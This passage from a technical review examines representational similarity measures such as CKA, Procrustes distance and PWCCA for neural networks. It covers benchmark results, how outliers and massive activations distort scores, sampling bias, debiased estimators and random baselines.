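Ding and colleagues resampled the 100 models 2,000 times to see which gaps between the measures' correlations were reliable. In layers 8 to 12, CKA's correlation was clearly lower than those of Procrustes and PWCCA. In earlier layers, most of the gaps could have been due to chance.

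This is the strongest evidence in the study that CKA misses some of what finetuning changes. The other measures detected a difference in behavior on misleading pairs even though the activations came only from ordinary MNLI sentences. The result also complicates the seed test, which treated every response to the seed as a fault, because here the seed changed how the models behaved. The measures that responded more to low-variance directions tracked that behavior better. CCA probably benefited from the models' shared starting point, since pretraining had not given each model different low-variance directions.

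### Where every measure failed

Ding and colleagues also finetuned ten copies of each of ten smaller pretrained models (BERT medium), giving 100 models. They tested these on sentence pairs that depend on antonyms or numbers. The average correlations were low for every measure, and at most layers the numerical results were not statistically significant. There were exceptions, such as a correlation of 0.26 for CKA at layer 6 on the numerical test, but with eight layers and several measures, a few higher values are expected.

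The results for 100 image classifiers trained from different seeds were no better. Across 19 kinds of image corruption, Procrustes correlations ranged from −0.23 for altered contrast to 0.17 for one type of noise, and CKA correlations had a similar range.

Ding and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the failures on language. Accuracy varied less than on HANS, which left less for a measure to track, and variation from two kinds of seed may be harder to account for than variation from one. A third possibility is that a single layer's activations on ordinary inputs don't contain enough information to predict these failures, in which case no similarity measure could succeed.

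### The ReSi benchmark

ReSi, the benchmark by Klabunde and colleagues, covers far more ground, with 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. It has six tests. Two compare models that differ only in their seed:

- **Accuracy difference.** Models with a larger accuracy gap should have less similar representations.
- **Output difference.** The same should hold for models that disagree more on individual examples.

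Three use groups of five models trained in different ways, and models from one group should be more similar to one another than to models from other groups:

- **Random labels.** The groups differ in how many training labels are random.
- **Shortcuts.** The training data contain an artificial clue to the label, such as a colored dot on each image, and the groups differ in how reliable the clue is.
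- **Augmentation.** The groups differ in how heavily the training inputs were altered, for instance by replacing words with synonyms.

The last test, **layer monotonicity**, uses one network at a time. Layers that are further apart should be less similar.

These are the results for BERT finetuned on MNLI. The three group tests use a score that is 1 for perfect separation and averages about 0.29 for random guesses. The other tests use rank correlation.

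| Test | CKA | Procrustes | SVCCA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Output difference (predicted probabilities) | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| Random labels | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Shortcuts | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Augmentation | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Layer monotonicity | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

PWCCA orders the layers of a single BERT model perfectly but compares separate models poorly, which is consistent with the seed test. The BERT models were pretrained with different seeds, so CCA-based measures were at a disadvantage in every test except the last.

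No measure won throughout. Klabunde and colleagues ranked all 24 by their median rank over tests, datasets and architectures:

| Measure | Graphs | Language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 11 | 1 | 8 |
| Procrustes distance | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| SVCCA | 19 | 8 | 22 |
| PWCCA | 22 | 17 | 16 |
| Eigenspace overlap | 18 | 23 | 14 |
| Distance correlation | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Eigenspace overlap equals mean squared CCA when the layers are centered and have equal width. Jaccard similarity, which compares each example's ten nearest neighbors in the two representations, performed best for images, and another neighbor-based measure performed best for graphs.

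Distance correlation has the most consistent ranks in the table. It resembles linear CKA but uses distances between examples where CKA in effect uses squared distances, so large distances dominate it less. It doesn't solve the problem of weak directions, though, since it is still 0.99997 between X and Y in the four-input example.

Preprocessing also affected the ranks. A version of Procrustes distance that skips dividing by the Frobenius norm ranked 5th on graphs, 4th on language and 11th on vision. The overall size of the activations evidently carries useful information only in some settings.

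The language ranks are probably unfair to CCA-based measures. One of the two language datasets, SST-2, has only 872 validation sentences. After centering, two 768-neuron layers lie in a space of 871 dimensions. If both layers have full rank, they share at least 768 + 768 − 871 = 665 dimensions, so at least 665 of their 768 canonical correlations are 1, regardless of what the networks learned. On MNLI, whose validation set is more than ten times larger, PWCCA scored 0.65 on the random-label test, compared with 0.27 on SST-2, which is no better than chance.

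ReSi's results are also less clear for models finetuned from the same pretrained weights. For copies of SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, finetuned on MNLI from different seeds, the correlation with differences in output probabilities was 0.08 for CKA, 0.39 for Procrustes and 0.53 for PWCCA, which resembles the HANS result. But for copies finetuned on SST-2, the correlation was 0.52 for CKA and 0.36 for Procrustes. For ALBERT, a variant of BERT, finetuned on MNLI, the correlation with how often two models chose different labels was 0.57 for CKA and −0.01 for Procrustes. Neither CKA's first place in language nor the HANS result is therefore enough to rank CKA against other measures for finetuned models in general.

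### From finished models to successive checkpoints

Neither study compares successive checkpoints from one training run. Ding and colleagues compared finished models, their layers, and copies with components deleted. ReSi also uses finished models and, except in its layer test, only the last hidden layer. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which also uses ReSi, explains that this layer feeds directly into the classifier and so stays close to the model's observed behavior. A measure's rank in ReSi is therefore weak evidence of how it behaves in the middle of a network.

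Checkpoints of one run share a seed, which removes the main reason PWCCA did badly. PWCCA might still respond to drift in low-variance directions that has no effect on function, and these tests can't show how much of that drift occurs during training. Two checkpoints a few hundred steps apart also differ less than models whose HANS accuracy ranges from 0 to 60%, so they are much harder to put in order.

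Deleting components one by one, starting with the smallest, is also an unusual change. Finetuning may strengthen a weak direction, or make it respond to different inputs (as in the change from X to Y), without removing anything.

Ding and colleagues' probe tests also could not penalize a measure for ignoring rotations that would make a previously trained probe fail, because each representation got a new probe. Neither study tested neuron-space overlap, which can detect these rotations.

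Researchers could apply the same method to checkpoints, but accuracy and distance from the first checkpoint usually both increase during training. Almost any measure that increases with the number of steps would therefore correlate well with accuracy, even if it were unrelated to function. A fairer test would compare several runs at the same step, or use an ability that improves and later declines, such as accuracy on an old task during finetuning on a new one.

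## How outliers and shifted groups of examples change CKA

CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, and an example far from the mean adds a lot of variance, so a few such examples can determine most of the score. If they are far from the mean at only one of two checkpoints, CKA can fall close to 0 even though the representations of the other examples haven't changed. CKA can also be close to 1 when those other representations have all changed, if the outliers are far from the mean at both checkpoints.

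### The limit when a group moves away

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out where CKA ends up when a group of examples moves. They take a centered representation X and make a copy in which some examples stay in place while all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between X and the copy approaches

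ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² × √PR,

where

- ρ is the share of examples that stay in place;
- m is the mean of those examples in X, so ‖m‖² is its squared distance from the overall mean;
- E‖x‖² is the average squared distance of all examples from the overall mean;
- PR is the *participation ratio*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², an estimate of how many dimensions X effectively uses. It is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and p if p directions share it equally.

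If a tenth of the examples stay in place, ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² is 0.5, and the participation ratio is 9, the limit is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5 × 3 ≈ 0.17. The limit is the same if that tenth moves and the rest stay, because centering removes any shift that all examples share.

The formula holds because a huge shift puts nearly all of the copy's variance along the direction of the shift, and an example's position along that direction shows only which group it belongs to. Let g be the unit vector whose entries sum to zero and take one value for the shifted examples and another for the rest. The copy's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of ggᵀ, so CKA approaches gᵀKg/‖K‖, where K is the Gram matrix of X. This limit depends on how much of X's variance already separated the two groups, not on the direction of the shift.

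The four-input example shows how much the limit can vary:

| Inputs that move | g | Limit of CKA |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | u₁ | 0.99995 |
| A | (3, −1, −1, −1)/√12 | 0.34 |
| A and C | u₂ | 0.01 |

Moving A and B hardly changes CKA because X already separates them strongly from C and D. CKA changes more when A and C move, because their weak separation from B and D becomes the dominant one.

For a single outlier, ρ is 1/n. With 10,000 examples, a participation ratio of 9 and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the mean, the limit is about 0.0003. But one example has to move about 54 times the typical distance from the mean just to bring CKA down to 0.75. If a tenth of the examples move together, as in the case above, twice the typical distance is enough.

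### Shifts that a classifier ignores

A linear classifier with weights w gives example x the score w · x. If the shift v is at right angles to w, then w · (x + cv) = w · x, so every example keeps its score and margin, but CKA still approaches the limit above. The shift would also leave the output of a network's next layer unchanged if v were at right angles to the weights of every neuron in that layer.

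In the four-input example, a classifier that uses neuron 2 separates A and C from B and D. Moving A and C by 10 along neuron 1 doesn't affect this classifier, but it lowers CKA to 0.50, and moving them by 30 lowers CKA to 0.11. A probe that uses the sign of neuron 1, however, would misclassify C after a shift of 10.

Davari and colleagues tested this on artificial and real representations. They drew 10,000 points from a 1,000-dimensional unit cube and another 10,000 from a cube whose center was 1.1 away, then moved the second cube in a random direction. No point moved relative to the others in its cube, but CKA quickly fell below 0.2, and the theorem gives a limit of about 0.11 here. RBF CKA also fell when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it. It did not fall at 0.2 times the median, but Kornblith and colleagues' layer matching got worse at that bandwidth.

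Davari and colleagues took real representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images from the last hidden layer of an image classifier. They fitted a linear classifier to these activations, then moved the activations of one class in a direction that did not cross the linear classifier's decision boundaries. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell to nearly 0, while the linear classifier stayed more than 90% accurate on both. Moving the activations of a single image also lowered CKA, but only at much larger distances.

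### Networks trained to produce a chosen CKA map

A *CKA map* is a grid of the CKA scores between every pair of layers in a network. To test whether the map constrains what a network can do, Davari and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to reproduce its original outputs while matching a target map. They automatically reduced the weight on matching the map whenever accuracy fell too far.

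| Target | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| High similarity between first and last layers | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| High similarity between all layers | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Low similarity between all layers | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They also produced maps that looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, while the networks' accuracies were between 85.3% and 85.7%. For the three targets in the table under linear CKA, average accuracy on corrupted images, which the networks had not trained on, also stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

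When the target was high similarity between all layers, a plot of the last hidden layer's principal components showed that many examples of one class had moved far from the rest. This was evidently the kind of shift that the theorem describes, even though the target did not specify how the activations should change.

These experiments show that networks with similar accuracy can have very different CKA maps. The extra objective directly rewarded manipulating the map, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training produces misleading maps. Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic shifts may not arise in many applications, and that they don't mean to cast doubt on linear CKA in general. They advise caution especially when a model's training procedure is unknown or uncontrolled, as with many downloaded pretrained models.

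### High scores between unrelated early layers

CKA can also be high without any manipulation. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images with one that had memorized random labels and one that had not been trained. CKA was relatively high in the early layers, although the networks' filters looked completely different, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

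Similarity between the input images probably explains high CKA scores in early layers. Two images with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the first few layers of almost any network, even a random one. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) calls the similarity between inputs a confounder for this reason, and proposes a version of CKA that adjusts for it. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that two networks learned the same thing. An untrained network, or the first checkpoint of the same run, is a useful baseline.

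### Dominant examples and blocks of similar layers

Large image classifiers provide a natural example of outliers controlling CKA. Their CKA maps often contain a *block structure*, a long run of consecutive layers that have high CKA with one another. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) found that this structure appears in networks that are large relative to their training data. Shrinking the training set made it appear in narrower networks too.

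In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the blocks to a small group of images. In the layers of a block, the first principal component holds most of the variance, so CKA is close to the squared cosine between the layers' first components. Most images had small projections onto this component, but a few had projections orders of magnitude larger than the median. These images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its random seed. Filling an image with its background color produced even larger activations.

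Nguyen and colleagues then removed these images from the probe set, without changing the networks. Removing the most dominant 10% eliminated the block in all three networks they examined, and removing 1% was enough in one of them. The block's high scores therefore reflected how the layers treated a few images, so they were not evidence that the layers treated the other images alike.

CKA with RBF and cosine kernels also responded to the dominant images, though the linear kernel produced the strongest blocks. Nguyen and colleagues also prevented blocks by adding a training penalty whenever a layer's first principal component held more than 20% of its variance. The penalty did not reduce accuracy, so the networks evidently didn't need such a dominant component to classify images well.

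The dominant images can change during training. In a network trained for 300 epochs, the CKA map changed little after epoch 20, but the images that produced the block kept changing until much later. When one image that dominated at the end of training temporarily lost its large activations, the network's representations also became less similar to their final state. CKA between two checkpoints can therefore dip because a few images start or stop dominating.

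### Very large activations in language models

In language models, the outliers are usually tokens. Many models produce *massive activations*, which are huge values in a few neurons at a few token positions, most often the first. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the first token's activation vector jumps by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the middle layers of several models.

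They also prove that one such token creates a dominant singular value. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then

σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

The right-hand side is the sum of the tokens' squared projections onto the first token's direction, and σ₁² is the largest such sum for any direction. In the middle layers of Pythia 410M, σ₁² accounted for almost all of the sum of squared activations. This result is for uncentered activations from one text, but with T tokens, centering removes only about 1/T of the outlier's squared length.

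Outlier tokens can greatly inflate CKA. Suppose a probe set consists of texts with 512 tokens each, and the first token's vector is the same in every text and 100 times as long as the others. If two checkpoints share this pattern, CKA between them is at least about 0.997, even if their activations for all the other tokens are unrelated. If the vector is 1,000 times as long, CKA is above 0.999999. A score like the 0.998 in *PRISM* is hard to interpret without knowing whether the probe set included such tokens.

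Massive activations also affect comparisons with early checkpoints. In two Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. The first tokens' representations shift greatly between checkpoints before and after that point, which can lower CKA regardless of how the other tokens' representations change.

In *LastOPD*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B before training the smaller model to imitate the larger one. CKA between the models' middle layers was as high as 0.99, even though they scored 24.5% and 82.9%, respectively, on a set of math problems. CKA was high for nearly every pairing of middle layers, so it gave little indication of which layers corresponded. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a few neurons with massive activations. The largest neuron's average activation was 47 times that of the median neuron in one model and 57 times in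 the other. When they removed the top 1% of neurons from each model, the best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth.

Researchers have several ways to limit the problem:

- **Leave out the first token.** *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) does this because including it made the average activations for any two words, even random ones, almost identical in direction.
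- **Leave out the largest neurons.** *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) drops the five neurons with the highest variance on unmodified text before computing CKA. It drops the same five from both representations.
- **Record activations after normalization.** *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) shows that the normalization step before each attention block turns these tokens into nearly constant vectors of moderate size. The first component in Pythia-160M likewise lost its dominance after the final normalization.

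Dropping particular neurons means CKA is no longer invariant to rotation. This matters little for two checkpoints of one run, because their neurons correspond. The model may also rely on the dropped neurons. When Yang and colleagues left such neurons out of the training objective for matching activations, the small model's final math score fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. Reporting CKA both with and without the outlier neurons is therefore safer than treating them as noise.

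### Categories in the probe set

Even without outliers, ordinary categories can dominate CKA if their means are far apart. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that agreement about categories dominates when the probe set contains many categories.

In a made-up example, two networks sort images into ten equally common and equally distant classes. In each network, differences between class means account for half the variance, spread equally over nine directions, and differences within classes account for the other half, spread equally over 500 directions. The networks agree completely on the class means but not at all on how images differ within a class. Each class-mean direction has 5.6% of the variance, while each within-class direction has only 0.1%. CKA squares these shares, so the score is 0.98. On images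 from a single class, CKA would be 0, apart from sampling error.

*Dogs aren't Cars* found that the vision models most similar under CKA were those with the lowest capacity. The paper attributes this to these models having little room for distinctive representations, so they rely on the category information that any competent classifier needs. When the probe set contained only dog breeds, differences between architectures became visible.

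A model finetuned to tell dog breeds apart may keep dogs, cars and ships in the same places relative to one another, so CKA between the original and finetuned models could be near 1 on a probe set that mixes all three. A probe set of only dogs would be more informative about how the representations of breeds changed, but the mixed set is the right one for checking whether the model still separates dogs from cars.

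### Kernels restricted to near neighbors

Another fix is to ignore distances between examples that are far apart. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) studies two versions. *kCKA* keeps only the kernel entries between each example and its k nearest neighbors. *MKA* also scales each example's similarities to its neighbors so that they sum to the same total for every example, which prevents a single outlier from having more weight than any other example.

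In a repeat of the test with two separated groups of points, CKA gave a low score, while kCKA and MKA settled at higher values as the distance between the groups grew. In an image classifier, the block structure was weaker under kCKA than under CKA, and weakest under MKA.

Results on real tasks were less one-sided. On part of the ReSi benchmark, MKA had the best average rank for image models, and the neighbor-based measures performed about equally well for graphs. But ordinary CKA with an RBF kernel clearly did best for language models. Distances between faraway examples evidently carry useful information for language models, or at least information that improves scores on ReSi.

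Near-neighbor kernels can also miss changes in weak directions. In the four-input example, A and B are each other's nearest neighbors in both X and Y, and so are C and D. With k = 1, a neighbor-based measure would show no difference between these checkpoints, even though neuron 2 separates different inputs in X than in Y. These measures are also largely insensitive to how groups are arranged relative to one another, which may be what training changed.

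### Whether subspace measures escape the problem

A shift along one direction has little effect on CCA. Every weighted sum of neurons at right angles to the shift stays the same, so two layers with p neurons still share at least p − 1 dimensions. Mean squared CCA therefore can't fall below (p − 1)/p, or 0.9987 for a layer with 768 neurons. The drawback is that CCA would barely change even if the shift mattered.

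Measures that take variance into account lose some of this protection. PWCCA gives a large outlying direction a large weight if the weights come from the shifted layer. SVCCA may keep only that direction, because it can account for more than 99% of the variance. SVCCA stayed at its maximum in Islam and colleagues' test, but the groups there were already separate before the shift. Davari and colleagues suggest Procrustes distance as a supplement to CKA, but shifts can affect it too. In the worked case where CKA tends to 0.17, Procrustes similarity tends to √(0.1/0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.24.

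The effect of outliers on neuron-space overlap depends on k. If the same few neurons have massive activations at both checkpoints, the first principal component will be nearly the same at both. With k = 1, the overlap is then close to 1 even if the other directions changed. With k = 10, the shared outlier contributes only 0.1 to the score. If the outlier appears between the two checkpoints, it replaces one of the top k components and lowers the overlap by up to about 1/k.

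Choosing k with a variance threshold is riskier. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that in models with very large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components explained 50–90% of the variance in those layers. In Llama-3-8B and an OLMo model, reaching the same percentages required hundreds. With an 80% threshold, we could therefore be comparing one direction in one model with hundreds in another.

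The choice of tokens may matter as much as the choice of model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports maximum activations of only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, whereas Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the first token's vector in the same model is normally about 100 times as long as the others. The lower figure may exclude the first token. If so, leaving that token out before computing the principal components would protect both a top-k comparison and CKA from its influence.

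## Sampling error in CKA and in subspace measures

A CKA score is computed on a limited set of inputs, the probe set, and a different probe set would give a somewhat different score. The true score is the one an unlimited supply of inputs would give. An estimate has *bias* if its average over many probe sets differs from the true score, and *variance* if it changes from one probe set to the next. Both usually shrink as the probe set grows. Differences between seeds and between checkpoints are real differences between networks, so a larger probe set makes their measurement more accurate but does not remove them.

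### Why unrelated representations look similar

Suppose every entry of X and Y is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution, with n examples and p neurons. The representations are unrelated, so the true CKA is 0. The score on a finite probe set follows from the two Gram matrices, ignoring small effects of centering:

- Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one example's activations, which is about p.
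- Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of p products with random signs. It averages 0, and its square averages p.

In the inner product of K and L, the n diagonal positions contribute about np², and the off-diagonal positions cancel on average. The inner product of K with itself is about np² + n²p = np(n + p), and the same goes for L. Ordinary CKA is therefore about

np² / (np(n + p)) = p/(p + n).

The only thing the two Gram matrices have in common is a large diagonal, because every example resembles itself.

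Mean squared CCA has a different bias. The two column spaces are random p-dimensional subspaces of a space with n − 1 dimensions, and one of them captures on average p/(n − 1) of the squared length of any vector in the other. The score is therefore about p/(n − 1), and it is exactly 1 once p reaches n − 1. For layers with 768 neurons:

| Examples | CKA, true score 0 | Mean squared CCA, true score 0 | CKA, true score 0.9 |
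|---|---|---|---|
| 290 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.91 |
| 100,000 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.90 |

The last column covers representations that share part of their signal. If the true score is c, the off-diagonal positions no longer cancel, and ordinary CKA is about (p + nc)/(p + n). This is a weighted average of 1 and the true score, so the gap between the score and 1 shrinks to n/(n + p) of its true size. With 768 neurons and 290 examples, only 27% of the gap remains, and a true score of 0.993 would appear as 0.998. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that, with a fixed number of examples, ordinary CKA tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true score. Bias can therefore hide a change between two checkpoints as well as make unrelated representations look similar.

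If the layers have different widths p and q, the bias for unrelated data is about the square root of the product of p/(p + n) and q/(q + n). *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and columns to random matrices with 10 to 250,000 columns. For these unrelated pairs, the formula gives a CKA of 0.07 at 10 columns and 0.71 at 250,000.

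Procrustes similarity needs even more examples because it doesn't square the singular values, so many small chance agreements add up to more. For unrelated isotropic data with n much larger than p, the similarity is about 0.85√(p/n), or roughly 0.23 for 768 neurons and 10,000 examples.

### Why real activations are biased less

The calculation above gave every direction the same variance, which real layers never have. Josse and Holmes (2013), in *Tests of independence and Beyond*, review a formula that covers the general case. If we randomly shuffle the examples of one representation, the average CKA over all shuffles is

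√(PR_X × PR_Y)/(n − 1),

where PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimensions from the previous section, computed on the probe set itself. A layer with 768 neurons but a participation ratio of 20 has a baseline of 0.07 with 290 examples, a tenth of the isotropic figure.

In the Pythia-160M layer whose first component holds 93% of the variance, the participation ratio is about 1.15, so the baseline with 290 examples is 0.004. Before training, the first component held about 4% of the variance, so the participation ratio was at least 25 and the baseline at least 0.09. The bias can therefore change during training even if the probe set and the width stay the same. Removing outlier tokens or neurons can also raise the bias, because the remaining variance is spread over more directions.

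CCA's bias depends only on the number of directions it compares, so it is not reduced in the same way. SVCCA has less bias because it keeps fewer directions.

Murphy and colleagues show how this bias can be mistaken for a finding. They compared layers of an image classifier with brain scans of people looking at 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the images were correctly paired than when they were shuffled. Debiased CKA was about zero for shuffled images and slightly positive for correctly paired ones. Only the debiased scores showed the expected pattern, in which early visual areas best match early layers.

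### The debiased estimator

Since the bias comes mainly from the diagonal, the main step in removing it is to leave the diagonal out. Debiased CKA uses an estimator of HSIC that works as follows:

1. Compute the Gram matrices K and L, and set their diagonal entries to zero.
2. Center each matrix with slightly altered divisors. From each off-diagonal entry, subtract the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2. Then add the sum of the whole matrix divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). Leave the diagonal at zero.
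3. Multiply the entries in matching positions, add up the results and divide by n(n − 3).
4. Do the same for K with itself and for L with itself, and divide the result of step 3 by the square root of their product.

The altered divisors are needed because ordinary centering subtracts means that include the example itself, which brings back a little of the bias. Josse and Holmes describe an earlier correction that only deletes the diagonal after centering. On unrelated data with 20 examples and 100 variables on each side, it gave scores near 0, while the ordinary coefficient gave about 0.85. Later work found that a small bias remained. Kwok and colleagues use a similar shortcut.

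Debiased CKA can be negative. The signals u₂ and u₃ from the four-input example are at right angles, so their ordinary CKA is 0. Two random signals on four inputs would have an average ordinary CKA of 1/3, so 0 is below chance, and debiased CKA is −0.5. Debiasing doesn't make CKA more sensitive to weak directions: for X and Y, the checkpoints where only the weak neuron changes, debiased CKA is 0.99985 and ordinary CKA is 0.9999.

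*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that debiased CKA averages exactly 0 over random shuffles of n examples, with a typical size of √(2/(n(n − 3))). This is 0.005 for 290 examples and 0.00014 for 10,000, regardless of the layers' width. Debiasing is now common in studies that compare different models. For instance, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports debiased CKA because ordinary CKA can be high even for random representations.

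Some bias remains, because a ratio of unbiased estimates isn't itself unbiased. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, found that this bias is much smaller than the bias from recording only some of the neurons. If two networks represent inputs identically in 100 effective dimensions and a researcher samples 100 separate neurons from each, debiased CKA is about 0.5 instead of 1. Neuroscientists have to sample neurons, but anyone with a network's weights can avoid this second bias by recording the whole layer.

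### Minibatches

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* computes debiased CKA in batches of 256 images, so that the activations of the whole dataset never have to be in memory at once. It computes three debiased HSIC values for each batch (X with Y, X with itself and Y with itself) and averages each over all batches before taking the ratio. The paper makes ten passes over the test set, regrouping the images each time, and proves that the result converges to the value for the full dataset.

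Averaging over batches requires the debiased estimator. With the ordinary estimator and batches of 256 images, unrelated isotropic layers of 768 neurons would score about 768/(768 + 256) = 0.75, no matter how many batches the program averaged. Batching still adds some variance, because the program never compares images from different batches. For linear CKA on layers of moderate width, the feature form gives the exact ordinary score without this added variance.

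### How many examples are enough

Variance shrinks more slowly than bias. *High-dimensional inference on covariance structures via the extended cross-data-matrix methodology* (2015) shows that the error of its estimator of the RV coefficient (the older name for linear CKA) shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many examples.

The best direct evidence comes from *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2025), which compares 64 vision models. It computed CKA between models on ImageNet subsets with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images from each of 1,000 classes, and checked how much the scores changed from one size to the next. Linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images. RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth (σ = 0.2) needed 30,000, presumably because it depends on each image's few close neighbors. In a further test with 500 random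 subsets for each pair among six of the models, linear CKA was stable at 10,000 images, while narrow RBF CKA still varied slightly more at 30,000.

Ten thousand is a useful starting point but not a universal threshold. The models in that study differ far more than neighboring checkpoints do, and a sample that can distinguish 0.4 from 0.6 may not be able to distinguish 0.998 from 0.999. Tokens also provide less independent information than the same number of images, and 10,000 tokens from 20 texts provide much less than 10,000 tokens from different texts.

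On the other hand, scores close to 1 have less sampling error than scores in the middle of the range. If K and L are the centered Gram matrices, then

1 − CKA = ½ ‖K/‖K‖ − L/‖L‖‖².

If the checkpoints are identical, the right-hand side is zero for every probe set, so there is no sampling error. If they are nearly identical, the gap and its error are both small. For example, if a new probe set changes the gap by 10%, a score of 0.998 moves by only 0.0002. A tiny drop in CKA can therefore be reproducible, which is one reason to doubt that noise explains why CKA shows so little during finetuning. However, if the gap depends on a few extreme examples, the score changes with whether the probe set includes them.

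### Why a top-k subspace can turn sharply

Unlike CKA, neuron-space overlap is unstable when the cutoff k falls between two principal components with nearly equal variance, because a slight change to the activations can rotate them into each other.

Let C be the layer's covariance matrix, whose eigenvectors are the principal components and whose eigenvalues are their variances. Another probe set, or another training step, changes it to C + E. Let V hold the top k eigenvectors of C, and let W hold the eigenvectors of C + E outside its top k. Write |A| for the largest singular value of a matrix A. If S = WᵀV, then |S| is the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new top-k subspaces. A bound on it takes three steps:

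1. WᵀEV = Wᵀ(C + E)V − WᵀCV = MS − SΛ, where Λ holds the top k eigenvalues of C, and M holds the eigenvalues of C + E outside its top k.
2. Let δ be the smallest eigenvalue in Λ minus the largest in M. If δ is positive, then |MS − SΛ| is at least δ|S|.
3. |WᵀEV| is at most |E|, because the columns of V and W are orthonormal.

So sin θ ≤ |E|/δ, or noise divided by the eigenvalue gap.

Suppose two neurons are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.02 and 1.00. On 10,000 examples, their sample covariance will typically be off by about √(1.02 × 1.00/10,000) ≈ 0.01. An error of that size rotates the top principal component by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.01/0.02 = 1, so θ is 22.5° and the component's overlap (squared cosine) with the true one is 0.85. If the variances were 2 and 1, the same error would rotate it by only 0.6°. With variances of 1.02 and 1.00, reducing the rotation to 1° would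 take over 8 million examples.

Training can have the same effect. If a weight update mixes the two neurons enough to give them a covariance of 0.01, the top-1 overlap between the checkpoints is 0.85 even with unlimited data, while CKA is 0.99995. The lower score reflects a real but unimportant change, since the two components still span the same plane. Printing the variances around the k-th component shows whether there is a large gap between the k-th variance and the next.

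### Baselines for overlap

Two random k-dimensional subspaces of an m-dimensional space have an average projection overlap of k/m, because a random direction has on average 1/m of its squared length along each axis. For subspaces of ten components in a layer of 768 neurons, the average overlap by chance is 0.013. An overlap of 0.3 is therefore far above chance, even though it is far below 1.

Repeated training runs are a more demanding baseline. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) finetuned two small language models several times and compared the top 16 directions of the changes to their weight matrices. The repeat runs used a new seed and a new sample of the same kind of data.

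| Updates compared | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of data, new seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Different kinds of data (instructions, Wikipedia, code) | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Random subspaces | 0.04 | 0.02 |

In Qwen, the updates from instruction training and Wikipedia training overlap by 0.22, but two runs on instructions overlap by only 0.32, so most of the mismatch comes from the seed and the sample. Altaf also trained Qwen on pairs of answers labeled by which one is better, and again with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The two updates overlapped by 0.27, about the same as two runs on the original labels (0.28). These overlaps compare directions in weight updates. The activations of two finetuned models would presumably overlap more, because both models' weights come mostly from the same pretrained model.

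For CKA and CCA, shuffling the examples of one representation gives a baseline without more training. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* takes a high percentile τ of the shuffled scores and rescales the real score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ. If a study reports the best score over many pairs of layers, the baseline must also use the best score from each shuffle, because comparing more pairs makes a high score more likely by chance. Related examples, such as tokens from one text, should be kept together when shuffling.

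Shi and colleagues found that this correction can create a misleading trend when applied to the maximum over layers. The layers with the largest number of effective dimensions set the threshold, but they may not be the ones that produced the best score. For the LLaMA-1 language models, the correction changed the trend between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. Debiased CKA avoids this problem because its baseline is 0 for every pair of layers.

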